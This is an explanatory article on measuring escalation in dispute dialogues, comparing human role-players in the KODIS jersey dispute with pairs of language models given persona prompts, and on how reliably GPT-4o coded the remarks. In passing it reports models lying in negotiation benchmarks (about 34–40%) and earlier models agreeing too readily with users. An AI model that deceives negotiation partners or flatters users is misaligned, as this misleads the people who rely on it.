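# Escalation and de-escalation in conflict dialogues between language models, and how they compare with human conversations

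## What counts as escalation in a dispute

Escalation in a dispute is a shift from calm or factual talk to threats, accusations and appeals to rules. De-escalation is the shift back. Negotiation researchers have tracked both in human conversations since at least the 1990s, usually by staging a quarrel, transcribing it and sorting the remarks by type. They now apply the same method to large language models by having two models argue a dispute.

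In an example from the *KODIS* corpus of role-played buyer-seller disputes (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025), a quarrel over a basketball jersey bought online escalates from complaints to threats and then insults. The buyer was certain that the listing promised a Kobe jersey and asked why the seller was lying. The seller told the buyer to look at the website again and offered to send the link. The buyer replied: "You changed the site after I purchased it. Expect more negative reviews". That reply adds a threat to a complaint about the facts. The seller answered with a bigger threat, to contact every other seller and post about the buyer on many other sites. The next two messages were insults, and soon afterwards the buyer walked away.

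### Disputes and deals

A dispute begins when one side makes a claim about a past wrong and the other side rejects it. Deal-making is bargaining over something new, such as the price of a car. Both are forms of negotiation, and Hale and colleagues object that language-processing researchers have studied deals so heavily that they tend to use "negotiation" for deals alone. The two differ mostly in what each side can do if the talks fail. A car buyer who dislikes one dealer can go to the next. The jersey buyer has already paid and the seller already has a bad review, so neither can start afresh with someone else, and both have to consider what they could lose if the dispute ends badly.

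Disputes also end without agreement more often than deal negotiations do. About 18% of the KODIS dialogues ended in an impasse, with one side walking away, against 3.5% in CaSiNo, a corpus of text-chat negotiations over camping supplies. The KODIS participants had a financial reason to settle, since a good settlement could earn them a bonus of up to $3 and an impasse paid a flat $0.70. The two tasks also differ in their scenario and in the issues being negotiated, so the fivefold gap probably does not come only from the difference between a dispute and a deal.

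Anger has different effects in deals and disputes. In a deal, an angry party often appears to have reached a limit, and the other side gives ground to save the agreement. Rice University (2018) reported a study by Hajo Adam and Jeanne Brett in which moderate anger won larger concessions than no anger, because people took it for toughness. Intense anger seemed inappropriate to them and worked less well than moderate anger. Expressing anger also left people feeling worse about the relationship, which matters more to two people already in a dispute than to a car dealer who will never see the customer again.

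Disputants usually respond to anger with more anger, plausibly because they have the means to retaliate. Yip and Schweinsberg (2017), summarising earlier experiments on competitive interactions, note that people concede to an angry opponent when they have no opportunity to undermine that opponent, and retaliate when they do. In the jersey scenario, both sides have this opportunity from the start because each has posted a negative review of the other and can post more.

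*The Positive and Negative Effects of Anger on Dispute Resolution* (Friedman, Anderson and colleagues, 2004) also found, using records of online mediation, that expressions of anger lowered the rate of resolution, partly because they provoked angry responses. The effect depended on who received the anger. Hale and Gratch (2026) review this study among others in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, and write that a disputant in a vulnerable position may not answer anger with anger.

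### Interests, rights and power

A disputant can make a threat calmly, so researchers need a way to classify what people say in a dispute separately from how they feel. The most widely used scheme in this line of work is the Interests-Rights-Power (IRP) framework, which William Ury, Jeanne Brett and Stephen Goldberg set out in 1988. It classifies remarks by whether they appeal to interests, rights or power.

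A remark about interests concerns what one or both parties want, need or fear. A remark about rights invokes a standard, such as a contract, a company policy or a norm of fairness. A remark about power threatens or coerces, and accusations usually count as power remarks too. *Rehearsal* (Shaikh, Chai and colleagues, 2023), a paper on teaching conflict resolution, gives workplace examples. Pointing out that a joint success would help a colleague's chances of promotion appeals to interests. "I was on call yesterday, and we rotate the job" appeals to rights, and "I'll be telling everyone about what you did here today" appeals to power.

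Ury, Brett and Goldberg also meant the framework as advice. According to Beyond Intractability's summary, *Reprise*, the parties should first try to settle a dispute by discussing their interests, and most disputes should end there if both sides act in good faith and with reasonable skill. Lytle, Brett and Shapiro (1999), in *Strategic Use of Interests, Rights, and Power to Resolve Disputes*, explain the preference for interests by comparing what each focus tends to produce. Talking about interests lets the parties learn each other's priorities. Talking about rights tends to produce a winner and a loser, or a compromise that misses gains both could have had. When the focus is power, each side tries to force concessions the other would not otherwise make.

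In the jersey dispute, for example, suppose the buyer cares mainly about the refund and the seller mainly about the bad review. If the seller refunded the money and the buyer took down the review, both would get most of what they wanted. They won't reach that trade if they spend the conversation arguing about whether the listing named a player.

Later studies group rights and power together as competitive moves and treat everything else as non-competitive. By then, Brett, Debra Shapiro and Anne Lytle had expanded the three original categories into a longer list of codes, but the competitive group still contains only rights and power. The group is broad, which affects how any count of escalation should be read. A clerk who apologises and explains that company policy does not allow something has made a competitive move, and so has someone who threatens to ruin a colleague's reputation. Tone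 does not affect the coding, so if the seller in the jersey dispute keeps saying politely that all sales are final, each repetition counts as competitive.

### Conflict spirals

The psychologist Dean Pruitt described an escalatory spiral in which one party expresses anger, the other responds in kind, and the exchange repeats until both are too entrenched to agree to a settlement they might have accepted at the outset.

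Hale and colleagues looked for this pattern in KODIS. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate the anger in each turn of the human-human dialogues from 0 to 1, then compared dialogues that ended in agreement with those that ended in an impasse. Buyers generally started out angrier than sellers. In the dialogues that ended in an impasse, sellers responded with anger and the buyers then grew angrier still. In those that ended in agreement, sellers mostly did not respond with anger, and the buyers calmed down. This fits Pruitt's account well, but it does not establish that the sellers' anger caused the impasses. The researchers sorted the dialogues by outcome after the fact, and a seller facing a more unreasonable buyer might have been both angrier and less likely to settle. The researchers also had no independent human ratings to check the model's ratings against.

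*Breaking the Bonds of Reciprocity in Negotiation* (Brett, Shapiro and Lytle, 1998) is the classic study of conflict spirals in terms of the parties' moves. It analysed transcripts of a simulated dispute and tested three strategies for breaking a spiral. Extreme distributive outcomes, in which one side takes nearly everything, were associated with a higher relative frequency of reciprocated contentious remarks. The study also confirmed that disputants can stop a spiral by the way they reply.

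*The Need to Standardly Assess How Dispute-resolvers Reach Agreement*, a later paper that develops a new measure of the three kinds of remark, reports the 1998 conclusion that a rights or power remark loses much of its escalating effect when the speaker adds a remark about interests. Such combined replies are especially important for coding de-escalation. In the jersey dispute, it might be enough for the seller to restate the no-refund rule and then ask what else would help, given that the jersey was a present for a sick child. The same paper reports that agreements were more evenly beneficial when a larger share of the talk concerned interests and a smaller share concerned rights or power. To its authors' knowledge, no one had tried to replicate these findings, so the evidence is thin for a result that so much later work relies on.

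Competitive moves are not always a mistake, and a disputant who never makes one may be giving in. Lytle and colleagues describe negotiators who cycle through interests, rights and power within one dispute, and they offer guidance on when rights and power are worth using.

*Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), the central study of language models in this setting, follows this tradition and defines escalation narrowly. A speaker escalates by answering a non-competitive move with a competitive one, and de-escalates by answering a competitive move with a non-competitive one. A competitive answer to a competitive move is called competitive reciprocity, not escalation.

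By these definitions, the four messages of the jersey exchange contain escalation, de-escalation and reciprocity. The buyer accused the seller of lying, and the seller responded by pointing to the website, which is de-escalation if coded as a statement of fact. The buyer then escalated by threatening more reviews. The seller's larger threat counts as reciprocity, although in ordinary English it was the worst escalation in the exchange. The codes depend on the kind of move, not its strength, so two speakers who trade ever harsher threats for ten turns may be coded as escalating only once. Most of what Pruitt meant by a spiral therefore appears in the reciprocity figures, and a low escalation ratio does not by itself mean that a conversation was peaceful.

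### Two models in place of two people

In a model-model dialogue, software gives one language model the buyer's role and another the seller's, and passes messages between them. The models can make offers, accept or reject them, or walk away. Kwon and colleagues built such dialogues to parallel the human ones in KODIS, using the same dispute over a jersey.

Hale and Gratch studied mixed dyads, with GPT-4o as the buyer and people as the sellers. In one dialogue, the model offered to return the jersey for a full refund if the seller's review was taken down, but said it would not apologize unless the seller admitted a mistake. The person playing the seller had been willing to refund the money a moment earlier, but now said they were done negotiating with customers like this one and predicted that loyal customers would see through the complaint. The dispute ended without agreement, even though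 a human mediator was present.

Without other instructions, a model argues in the manner it learned in training. Researchers vary that manner with a persona prompt, a set of instructions for playing a particular character. The prompt adds text that the model takes into account when it writes, but does not change the model itself. A persona may be a personality, an emotion or a style of handling conflict.

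The usual basis for personality is the Big Five, a set of traits psychologists use to describe how people differ. Extraversion is roughly sociability and assertiveness. Agreeableness covers warmth, trust and willingness to cooperate, and conscientiousness covers order and self-discipline. Neuroticism is a tendency to feel worry, irritation and other negative emotions. Openness is curiosity and a taste for new ideas. Kwon and colleagues wrote prompts for these traits using 70 pairs of opposite adjectives that earlier research had linked to them. Each model received fifteen adjectives, three for each trait, with "very" in front for a strong version of the trait, "a bit" for a weak one and no modifier for a moderate one. For example, a prompt might describe the model as very talkative and a bit tense.

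Such traits may affect how models behave in a dispute, because they affect how people do. In the human studies that Kwon and colleagues review, extraverted and agreeable people tended to handle conflict cooperatively, especially when the other party also cooperated. Agreeable people preferred negotiating to asserting power. People high in neuroticism tended either to avoid conflict or to try to dominate it, whatever their partner did. However, most of this evidence comes from questionnaires and simplified decision tasks, and people may not handle conflict the way they say they do, for example when a seller accuses them of lying.

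### Why compare models with people

How closely a model must match human escalation depends on its purpose, and the match must be closest when the model stands in for a person in research. Hale and Gratch wanted disputes that needed a mediator. Impasses in KODIS typically arose when a seller responded to a buyer's anger with anger, but many human buyers never showed any, so the researchers used a model as the buyer. Such a study can provide evidence about human sellers only to the extent that the model provokes them much as a human buyer would.

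Training people to handle conflict is a second use of the IRP categories. Shaikh and colleagues found that the models of 2023 tended to agree with the user too quickly, which made them poor practice partners. Their system, Rehearsal, therefore has the model choose its next move from the IRP categories before it writes the message. In a test with 40 participants, some practised with Rehearsal while a control group studied lecture material on the same theory. Everyone then went through a live conflict with a person working for the researchers. Those who had practised with Rehearsal used on average 67% fewer competitive strategies than the control group and twice as many cooperative ones.

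Models may also take part in disputes on someone's behalf. Hale and colleagues list replacing customer service agents as a possible application of their corpus, and Hale and Gratch found that AI mediators reduced negative emotion better than novice human mediators did. In these roles it is not obvious that models should behave much like people, and the human figures serve as a baseline to improve on. A shop would presumably prefer an agent that answers threats more calmly than its staff do, as long as the agent does not give away refunds to avoid an argument.

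Kwon and colleagues focus mainly on models as stand-ins for people. They argue that much earlier work assumed a model told to be disagreeable or neurotic would behave like a person with that trait, and checked only whether the trait showed in the model's writing. A model can sound neurotic and still make threats when neurotic people would not.

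## How the human and model dialogues are produced

The human dialogues come from an online role-play in which two paid strangers argue over a $75 basketball jersey. Kwon and colleagues then had pairs of language models argue over the same jersey, with a prompt in place of the instructions that people read. The story and roles are the same, but other differences between the two procedures could raise or lower the escalation and de-escalation ratios, regardless of the models' own tendencies.

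### Two stories about one jersey

Hale and colleagues designed the KODIS scenario to provoke strong emotions and entrenched positions. They gave each side a different version of events, so a player who believes the instructions has good reason to think the other player is lying.

The buyer reads that their terminally ill nephew is a great fan of the basketball player Kobe Bryant. The buyer paid $75 for a replica of the jersey from Bryant's last championship, which the website clearly described as his, but received the jersey of a player they had never heard of. When the buyer asked for the right one, the seller replied that the listing was for a Los Angeles Lakers jersey, not a specific player's, and that all sales were final. The buyer then noticed that Bryant's name had disappeared from the website, and posted a review warning other customers. The seller answered with a review calling the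 buyer a "SMARTASS, SLANDERER and a FRAUD".

In the seller's version, the website always stated that the jersey was not for a specific player. The seller runs a successful online shop with a near-spotless reputation and mailed the item promptly. Two weeks later, the buyer demanded a refund. The seller has seen a review suggesting that this buyer gave an earlier seller trouble, and suspects the buyer is trying to extort a lower price. The buyer's own review called the seller a "LIAR AND A CROOK".

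Neither text includes the original listing, so the players cannot settle the factual dispute by checking it. The texts also give both sides accusations to make and a rule to cite. A seller who insists that all sales are final, or a buyer who objects to being called a fraud, may only be repeating the instructions. Some of the competitive talk in both the human and model dialogues therefore comes from the instructions.

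### Points, pay and the chat

Before the argument, each participant divides 100 points among four goals by how much each matters. The buyer's goals are to receive a refund, have the seller's review removed, keep the buyer's own review up, and receive a formal apology. The seller's goals are the same with the roles reversed, except that the seller wants to avoid giving a refund. Participants also write a sentence justifying their choices. One justified keeping a bad review up by writing that the other party was "a crook and will defraud others".

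The points determine the bonus. A participant's score is the sum, over the issues, of the points placed on each issue multiplied by how far the agreement achieves it:

score = Σ (points on the issue × level achieved)

The level is 1 for a goal fully achieved, 0.5 for a partial refund, and 0 for a goal not achieved. A participant receives a percentage of the $3 bonus equal to their score out of 100. Hale and Gratch give the average buyer's priorities in KODIS as 57 points for the refund, 16 for removing the seller's review, 14 for keeping the buyer's own review, and 13 for an apology. A buyer with these priorities who settled for a partial refund and the removal of both reviews would score 28.5 + 16 = 44.5 points and receive about $1.34.

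An impasse pays a flat $0.70, so any agreement worth fewer than about 23 points pays less than walking away. In the jersey exchange quoted earlier, the seller's last offer was no refund, no apologies and the removal of both reviews. For a buyer with average priorities, this is worth 16 points, or $0.48. The buyer who walked away may have been furious, but with those priorities they also earned more by leaving than by accepting.

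The argument takes place in a text chat. The buyer writes first, and the two then take turns, with each person's screen inactive until the other replies. After eight messages, either can use a menu to propose a final agreement, which the other can accept, reject or counter. The same menu lets either side walk away. Participants see on-screen instructions to stay on topic and try to resolve their issues, along with a warning that short or meaningless messages earn no payment.

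Participants received $3.50 for completing the task, whatever the result. *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (2025), another analysis of the corpus, reports that the work took about twenty minutes including questionnaires, for a base rate of $10.50 an hour.

### Who took part

Hale and colleagues recruited 4,061 participants from more than 75 countries between November 2023 and June 2024 through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. They excluded anyone who failed simple attention checks, such as saying how many legs a cat has or describing the flavour of a tomato. The project has continued to collect data, and the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Conflict Scenario* page now lists more than 7,000 participants from 77 countries.

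Each of the original participants waited up to seven minutes for someone with the opposite role, and if nobody came, they argued with GPT-4 instead. The researchers implied that every partner was human and told participants the truth afterwards. Their counts by country add up to 1,656 human-human dyads, half of them between two people in the United States, and 749 people who argued with the model.

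Kwon and colleagues left out the conversations with GPT-4 and kept only the 248 human-human dialogues with complete personality information for both speakers. These make up about 15% of the human-human dialogues in the original corpus and may not be typical of the rest. An earlier study by the same group, *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025), selected 248 dialogues in the same way. It reported that 13% ended with someone walking away, compared with about 18% in the full corpus. Chance could explain much of that gap in a sample of this size. But if the selected pairs really were more peaceful, the human benchmark would show less escalation than the full corpus.

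### The same dispute between two models

Kwon and colleagues generated the model dialogues by having each model argue against another copy of itself. They produced 500 dialogues with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and 250 each with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and say the numbers differ for practical reasons. Their supplement attributes all three sets to Claude, but this is almost certainly a copying error, since its headings name three different models.

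Each copy of the model receives a prompt with a personality, the buyer's or seller's story, a list of issues and how much each one matters, rules for negotiating, and sample dialogues. A dialogue ends when one side accepts an offer or walks away. If neither happens within 25 rounds, the researchers record no agreement.

To assign personalities, they scored each Big Five trait on a six-point scale, with three levels in each direction (for example, three for agreeable and three for disagreeable). They sampled the levels in proportion to their frequency among the human participants and expressed the result as the fifteen adjectives described earlier. Kwon and colleagues built profiles the same way in the 2025 study, choosing the adjectives for each trait at random from those that matched its direction.

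This makes the models resemble the human participants as a group, but it does not pair each model dialogue with a human one. The six-point scale also has no midpoint, so each model must be at least "a bit" agreeable or disagreeable, and a person who is neither has no exact equivalent among the models.

In one dialogue between two copies of Claude, the buyer opens by demanding that the seller remove a false review and apologize for misleading people about the jersey. The seller refuses and says the buyer lied. They argue briefly about whether the listing mentioned Bryant, then bargain over the reviews and apologies. Nine of the thirteen messages before the formal offer combine a concession with a condition, such as offering to remove one review if the other side removes its own. The buyer eventually drops the demand for a refund, they agree to remove both reviews, and the seller agrees to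 apologize.

### Differences between the two procedures

The table sets out the main differences. Where it says "none reported", the published descriptions mention no such feature.

| Feature | People in KODIS | Models in the 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | Chosen by each participant, who divides 100 points | Random, except that the weight on an apology depends on agreeableness |
| Personality | The participant's own, reported in a questionnaire | Fifteen adjectives in the prompt |
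| Rules for negotiating | Stay on topic and try to resolve the issues | Offer a trade-off when rejecting an offer, change approach after a firm refusal, negotiate at least three issues |
| Sample dialogues | None reported | Included in the prompt |
| Reward | $3.50, plus a bonus of up to $3 | A score explained in the prompt |
| Minimum length | Eight messages before a final offer or walking away | None reported |
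| Maximum length | None reported | 25 rounds |
| Partner | A different person | Another copy of the same model |

The rules for negotiating probably matter most. When a model rejects an offer, the prompt requires it to "Always offer a clear trade-off", such as a compromise or concession. Proposals and concessions both count as cooperative moves, so a model that follows the rule will tend to produce non-competitive language when a person might just refuse. One human seller in the later experiment by Hale and Gratch wrote "NO REFUND ALL SALES ARE FINAL PERIOD", which would break the models' rules if sent in reply to an offer.

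The rule should lower the escalation ratio, because a refusal is less likely to consist only of a threat or an appeal to policy. It should raise the de-escalation ratio when an offer comes with an accusation, because the model has to answer with its own proposal. The size of both effects depends on how the coding treats messages that contain both an accusation and an offer, as many in the Claude dialogue do.

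The other two rules have a similar effect. Under one, a model should change its strategy if the partner clearly refuses something, such as an apology. This discourages deadlocks in which a buyer keeps demanding a refund and a seller keeps citing the no-refund policy. The other requires the models to negotiate at least three issues, which gives them more to trade and less reason to keep arguing about the listing. People could do all of this too, but the instructions published with KODIS do not require it.

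Kwon and colleagues found that the models made more proposals and concessions than people did, and interpreted this as a more transactional style. The rules in the prompt require much of that style, so researchers would need a second set of dialogues without the rules to separate the models' own habits from the effect of following instructions. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that small changes in a prompt may alter behaviour and that they did not test for this.

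Evidence from another setting suggests that such changes can be large. In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4 the first part of real meetings and debates and asked them to write the next thirty turns. They then counted behaviours such as interruptions, evasive answers and persistent disagreement in the models' turns and in what the speakers had actually said. The models produced far fewer of these behaviours than people had when the prompt simply requested human-like conversation. They produced too many when the prompt listed the behaviours and requested them at the rate seen earlier in the conversation. The experiment cannot show how much the rules changed the jersey disputes, because threats were not counted and a single model wrote all the speakers'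 lines. It does suggest that models may lean towards cooperation even without being told to compromise.

Because the rules instruct the models to trade, they could easily explain why a model escalates less than people do, but they cannot easily explain why one escalates more. Comparisons between the three models are safer because all of them were given the same rules, although one may have followed them more closely than another. The rules did not make every model conciliatory. In the 2025 study, which used an earlier version of the prompt, Kwon and colleagues found that 53% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's dialogues ended with one side walking away, while none of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did.

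**Sample dialogues.** The prompt labels its sample dialogues as reference only, but language models readily copy the tone and form of examples even when they are labeled this way. Friendly samples would reduce escalation, and hostile ones would increase it. The published excerpt of the prompt has only a placeholder where the samples go, so readers can't tell from it which effect is more likely.

**Priorities.** Human buyers placed more than half their points on the refund. Most of the models' priority weights were random, so the refund mattered no more to a typical simulated buyer than several other things. This probably reduces appeals to rules, since sellers cite the no-refund policy in response to demands for a refund. The effect on threats and accusations is harder to predict, because a buyer who cares most about an apology has to argue that the seller did something wrong. The Claude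 buyer who gave up the refund spent much of the conversation arguing this.

Kwon and colleagues set the weight on an apology differently because of a pattern in the human data. In a regression, which estimates how one quantity changes with another, each additional point of agreeableness went with an increase of 2.13 in the importance of an apology (p = .02). They built this relationship into the models' priorities, so agreeable and disagreeable models differ in the weight they give an apology as well as in the adjectives that describe how they should behave. An agreeable model may press harder for an apology and meet more resistance, which would partly hide any calming effect of its personality.

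It is also unclear how closely either group kept to its stated priorities. In the 2025 study, Kwon and colleagues noticed that models sometimes bargained in ways that did not fit the priorities they had been given. When Hale and Gratch asked their human participants to state their preferences again after the dispute, the two sets of answers correlated only moderately (ρ = .58).

Human participants earned less if they failed to reach a good agreement, and their fixed base pay gave them a reason to finish quickly. Both incentives should encourage settlement and discourage long exchanges of threats. However, a participant offered less than the $0.70 paid for an impasse has no financial reason to stay polite. Models are also scored, but they gain nothing by finishing early. On balance, the incentives probably make the human dialogues somewhat calmer, which would make the models look more prone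 to escalate by comparison.

**Length.** The eight-message minimum could raise or lower the human ratios. People who agree after four messages have to keep talking and may fill the space with thanks and details, while those who would have stormed off by then have to keep arguing. The models could stop sooner but generally did not. In the 2025 study, human dialogues averaged 5.5 rounds, Claude's 7.3 and Gemini's 11.6. Longer dialogues include more of the late stage of a dispute, when the two sides have either begun to agree or become stuck. Length alone does not raise a ratio, because the number of replies grows along with the number of chances to escalate.

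A human conversation may pair a patient person with an irritable one, but two copies of a model share the tendencies it learned in training, even though they have different adjectives and roles. If the model tends to be calm, each copy receives mostly calm messages, and researchers see few examples of how it responds to threats. If it tends to answer threats with threats, both copies will do so, and the dispute can escalate faster than one between two different people. Pairing a model with itself is therefore likely to exaggerate its tendencies in both directions, and it doesn't show how the model would behave towards a human opponent.

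### The age of the models

Newer systems have replaced all three models that Kwon and colleagues tested, and had begun to replace them before the study appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in March 2026. In February, *PieArena* (2026), a set of negotiation tests, reported results for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. By October, *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of conflict between AI agents that use computers, covered Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

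Nobody appears to have repeated the KODIS comparison with models from 2026. *PieArena* measures how well newer models bargain and how often they lie (about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro and 34% for GPT-5.2), but these results are little help in predicting whether the models would answer a calm message with a threat. Hale and Gratch reused the jersey dispute in September 2026 with GPT-5 models as mediators, but they kept the older GPT-4o as the buyer. They leave to future studies whether other models would better represent human disputants.

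The ratios in the 2026 study therefore describe GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash under one prompt. There is no good reason to assume that a newer model from the same company would behave similarly. Even the two closely related OpenAI models in the 2025 study differed somewhat. GPT-4.1's dialogues ended with one side walking away 22% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-4.1-mini, whose dialogues ran nearly two rounds longer on average.

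## How each utterance is coded

Kwon and colleagues sorted what people and models said in the jersey dispute into nine codes, based on the list that Brett, Shapiro and Lytle published in 1998. GPT-4o assigned the codes, and three people checked a sample of them. Only two of the codes, Power and Rights, count as competitive.

| Group | Code | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Proposal | A concrete idea for resolving the conflict | "The best offer I can give you is a partial refund" |
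| Cooperative | Concession | A change of position in response to a proposal | "Ok fine, I will give you a refund instead" |
| Cooperative | Interests | A reference to either side's needs, wants or concerns | "I understand you want this refund because of your nephew" |
| Cooperative | Positive Expectations | Optimism based on common goals or similarities | "You and I both want to conclude this conversation well" |
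| Neutral | Facts | Information about the situation, or a request for it | "The product you bought was not from my website" |
| Neutral | Procedural | A remark about how to run the conversation, or a greeting | "Hello, can we please talk about this issue?" |
| Competitive | Power | A threat or accusation meant to force a resolution | "You are a liar, I will write more negative things about you!" |
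| Competitive | Rights | An appeal to rules, norms or fairness | "According to the policy, I cannot give you a refund" |
| Residual | Residual | Anything else, mostly apologies, thanks and brief agreement | "Ok I will" |

The prompt for GPT-4o narrows the definition of Interests. Wanting a refund, an apology or the removal of a review counts only if the speaker gives a reason. For example, "I want my money back" does not count unless the buyer adds a reason, such as that the jersey was for a sick nephew.

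### Splitting a turn into segments

A turn is everything one speaker writes before the other replies, so it may contain an apology, a denial and a threat. Kwon and colleagues (2025) told annotators to give a separate code to each sequence of a subject and a verb. In their example, a speaker proposes a compromise and then adds "Otherwise, I will fire you", so the turn contains both a Proposal and a Power move.

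The KODIS quarrel that ended in insults opened with three milder messages. An illustrative coding, using the published definitions, looks like this:

| Speaker | Segment | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | "I did not deserve a negative review" | Rights |
| Buyer | "Please remove it" | Proposal |
| Seller | "I am really sorry about that" | Residual |
| Seller | Claims to have told other sellers only the truth | Facts |
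| Seller | Denies that the jersey was for a specific player | Facts |
| Seller | "all sales were final" | Rights |
| Buyer | Insists that the site promised a Kobe jersey | Facts |
| Buyer | "you sent me the wrong one" | Facts |
| Buyer | "lied about it" | Power |
| Buyer | "That's fraud" | Power |
| Buyer | "At least give me a refund" | Proposal |

All three turns contain both competitive and non-competitive segments, so the ratios depend on how researchers classify a mixed turn. Some of the codes are also debatable. "That's fraud" could be an accusation (Power) or a claim that the seller broke the law (Rights), but both are competitive, so the choice doesn't affect the ratios. The code for the buyer's opening remark matters more, because a coder who read the remark as a denial of wrongdoing rather than an appeal to fairness would choose Facts, and the whole turn would become non-competitive.

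The seller's message is a single sentence, so a coder who gave each sentence one code would have to choose between the apology, the denials and the no-refund rule. GPT-4o may have had to make this choice, because it was told to give the strategy that fits "each sentence", while the annotators were told to give a code for each subject and verb.

*An Application of Large Language Models to Coding Negotiation Transcripts* (Friedman, Cho and colleagues, 2024) describes the trade-off between units of coding. Whole turns are easy to identify but can be ambiguous to code. Smaller "thought units" are easier to code, but people need almost as long to mark them out reliably as to code them. Sentences fall in between and depend on punctuation, so coding by sentence could affect human and model dialogues differently. In the Claude dialogue that Kwon and colleagues published, every message before the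 formal offer is one sentence, often with a dash between an accusation and an offer. People typing in a chat may break the same content into several short sentences.

### Denials, refusals and insults

The competitive group includes polite appeals to policy but excludes some hostile remarks, such as flat denials of the other side's facts, which count as neutral. In the Claude dialogue, the buyer says the listing mentioned Kobe Bryant and the seller replies, "Never mentioned Kobe in my listing". Under the published definitions, this is a statement of fact, although it implies that the buyer is lying. Openly accusing the buyer of lying would count as Power.

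Such denials are probably common in KODIS, because the instructions give the two sides incompatible accounts of the listing. Kwon and colleagues found that people used Facts more than any other code. Some of those statements must have been attempts to clear up a misunderstanding, and others were hostile. The human dialogues may therefore be more hostile than their share of competitive codes suggests. A model that turns the same disagreement into an accusation will also appear more competitive than a person who only denies the claim.

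The scheme also has no code for refusals. "I will offer you no refund" neither threatens the buyer nor cites a rule, so a coder would probably choose Facts, Proposal or Residual, all of which are non-competitive. Friedman and colleagues began with a longer scheme that has a separate code for rejecting an offer. Some insults don't fit a specific code either. Calling someone a thief is an accusation and therefore Power, but "Go screw yourself" contains no threat, accusation or rule. A coder who read the definitions literally would put it in Residual, with thanks and apologies.

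### How people checked GPT-4o's codes

Kwon and colleagues checked GPT-4o's coding on 25 human dialogues, about 10% of their sample. The annotators were two undergraduates and one of the researchers, a graduate student. They first tried to choose the codes themselves, but agreement was low. The researchers then showed them GPT-4o's codes and asked them to mark each one correct or incorrect.

The codes that the annotators accepted became the reference labels, and the team discussed the rejected ones further. Kwon and colleagues then compared GPT-4o's output from the final prompt with the reference labels for 25 dialogues, apparently the same ones the annotators had reviewed. They used the same procedure to code the remaining human dialogues and all of the model dialogues.

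They report three statistics:

- **A-Kappa** measures how far the annotators agreed with one another about whether GPT-4o's codes were correct. It ranged from 0.81 for Facts to 0.89 for Power.
- **Accuracy** is the share of GPT-4o's codes that matched the reference labels. It was 81%, so about one code in five was wrong.
- **F1** combines two measures of performance on a single code. Precision is the share of segments labelled Power, for example, that really are Power. Recall is the share of real Power segments that the coder finds. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is high only if both are high. The average across the nine codes was 0.79.

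A-Kappa is a variant of kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa can be low even when people agree about most items, if one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two annotators each mark 90 of 100 codes correct, and give the same answer for 90 of the 100. They would agree on 82 by chance, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Similarly, in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of persuasion in voice conversations with AI, a researcher and a language model agreed on 94.7% of their judgements about sycophancy, but kappa was 0.64. A version of kappa that adjusts for the imbalance was 0.90.

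Kwon and colleagues chose A-Kappa because it makes this kind of adjustment. That is reasonable, but an adjusted value can hide disagreement about the rarer answer. The two annotators in the example agreed on 90% of the codes overall, but each marked ten codes incorrect and only five of those were the same.

A high A-Kappa also does not mean that GPT-4o's codes were right, since annotators can agree that a code is wrong. Positive Expectations, for example, has one of the higher A-Kappa values but the lowest F1. The table gives both figures for each code, along with the accuracy that Shaikh and colleagues reported for the classifier in Rehearsal, their system for practising conflict.

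| Code | A-Kappa between annotators | F1 for GPT-4o | Accuracy in Rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 0.85 | 0.83 | 86% |
| Concession | 0.84 | 0.79 | 86% |
| Interests | 0.82 | 0.75 | 66% |
| Positive Expectations | 0.86 | 0.69 | 79% |
| Facts | 0.81 | 0.86 | 79% |
| Procedural | 0.87 | 0.81 | None reported |
| Power | 0.89 | 0.78 | 87% |
| Rights | 0.87 | 0.83 | 93% |
| Residual | 0.86 | 0.75 | None reported |

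Measuring escalation depends on how well GPT-4o separates competitive segments from the rest. Kwon and colleagues give an F1 of 0.81 for the competitive group, but this appears to be the average of the scores for Power and Rights. That average falls when GPT-4o confuses the two, even though such errors would not change an escalation ratio. The F1 for separating competitive from non-competitive segments must be at least 0.78, the lower of the two scores, and could be well above 0.81 if many of the errors were confusions between Power and Rights.

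### Judging a code and choosing one

Annotators can agree that a suggested code is acceptable even if they would have chosen different codes themselves. For example, one annotator might code "That's fraud" as Power and another as Rights, but both might accept Power if GPT-4o suggested it. The high A-Kappa values therefore do not show that the annotators had resolved the disagreements that made them abandon direct labelling.

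The suggestions may also have influenced the annotators' judgments. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) had 410 people label text for subjective tasks, some with suggestions from a language model. Those who saw suggestions often adopted them and felt more confident in their labels. Scoring models against the assisted labels instead of unassisted ones raised F1 for some labels by as much as 0.56. The participants were crowdworkers, and trained annotators may be harder to sway. But Kwon and colleagues also used labels that people had reviewed rather than produced themselves, so their 81% is probably somewhat too high.

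*How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026), a study of conversations about charitable donations, reports both kinds of check. An expert accepted 84 of 100 codes suggested by a language model. The codes agreed only moderately with labels that other people had produced independently (kappa = 0.507), even after the researchers reduced the codes to three broad groups. Part of that gap comes from differences between the two coding schemes.

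For the 2025 study, Kwon and colleagues coded the dialogues with GPT-4.1, which also reached 81% accuracy, although the annotators had reviewed suggestions from GPT-4o. This result is more reassuring, because GPT-4.1 should have done worse if the reference labels strongly favoured GPT-4o's way of coding. However, the two models come from the same company and may make similar mistakes.

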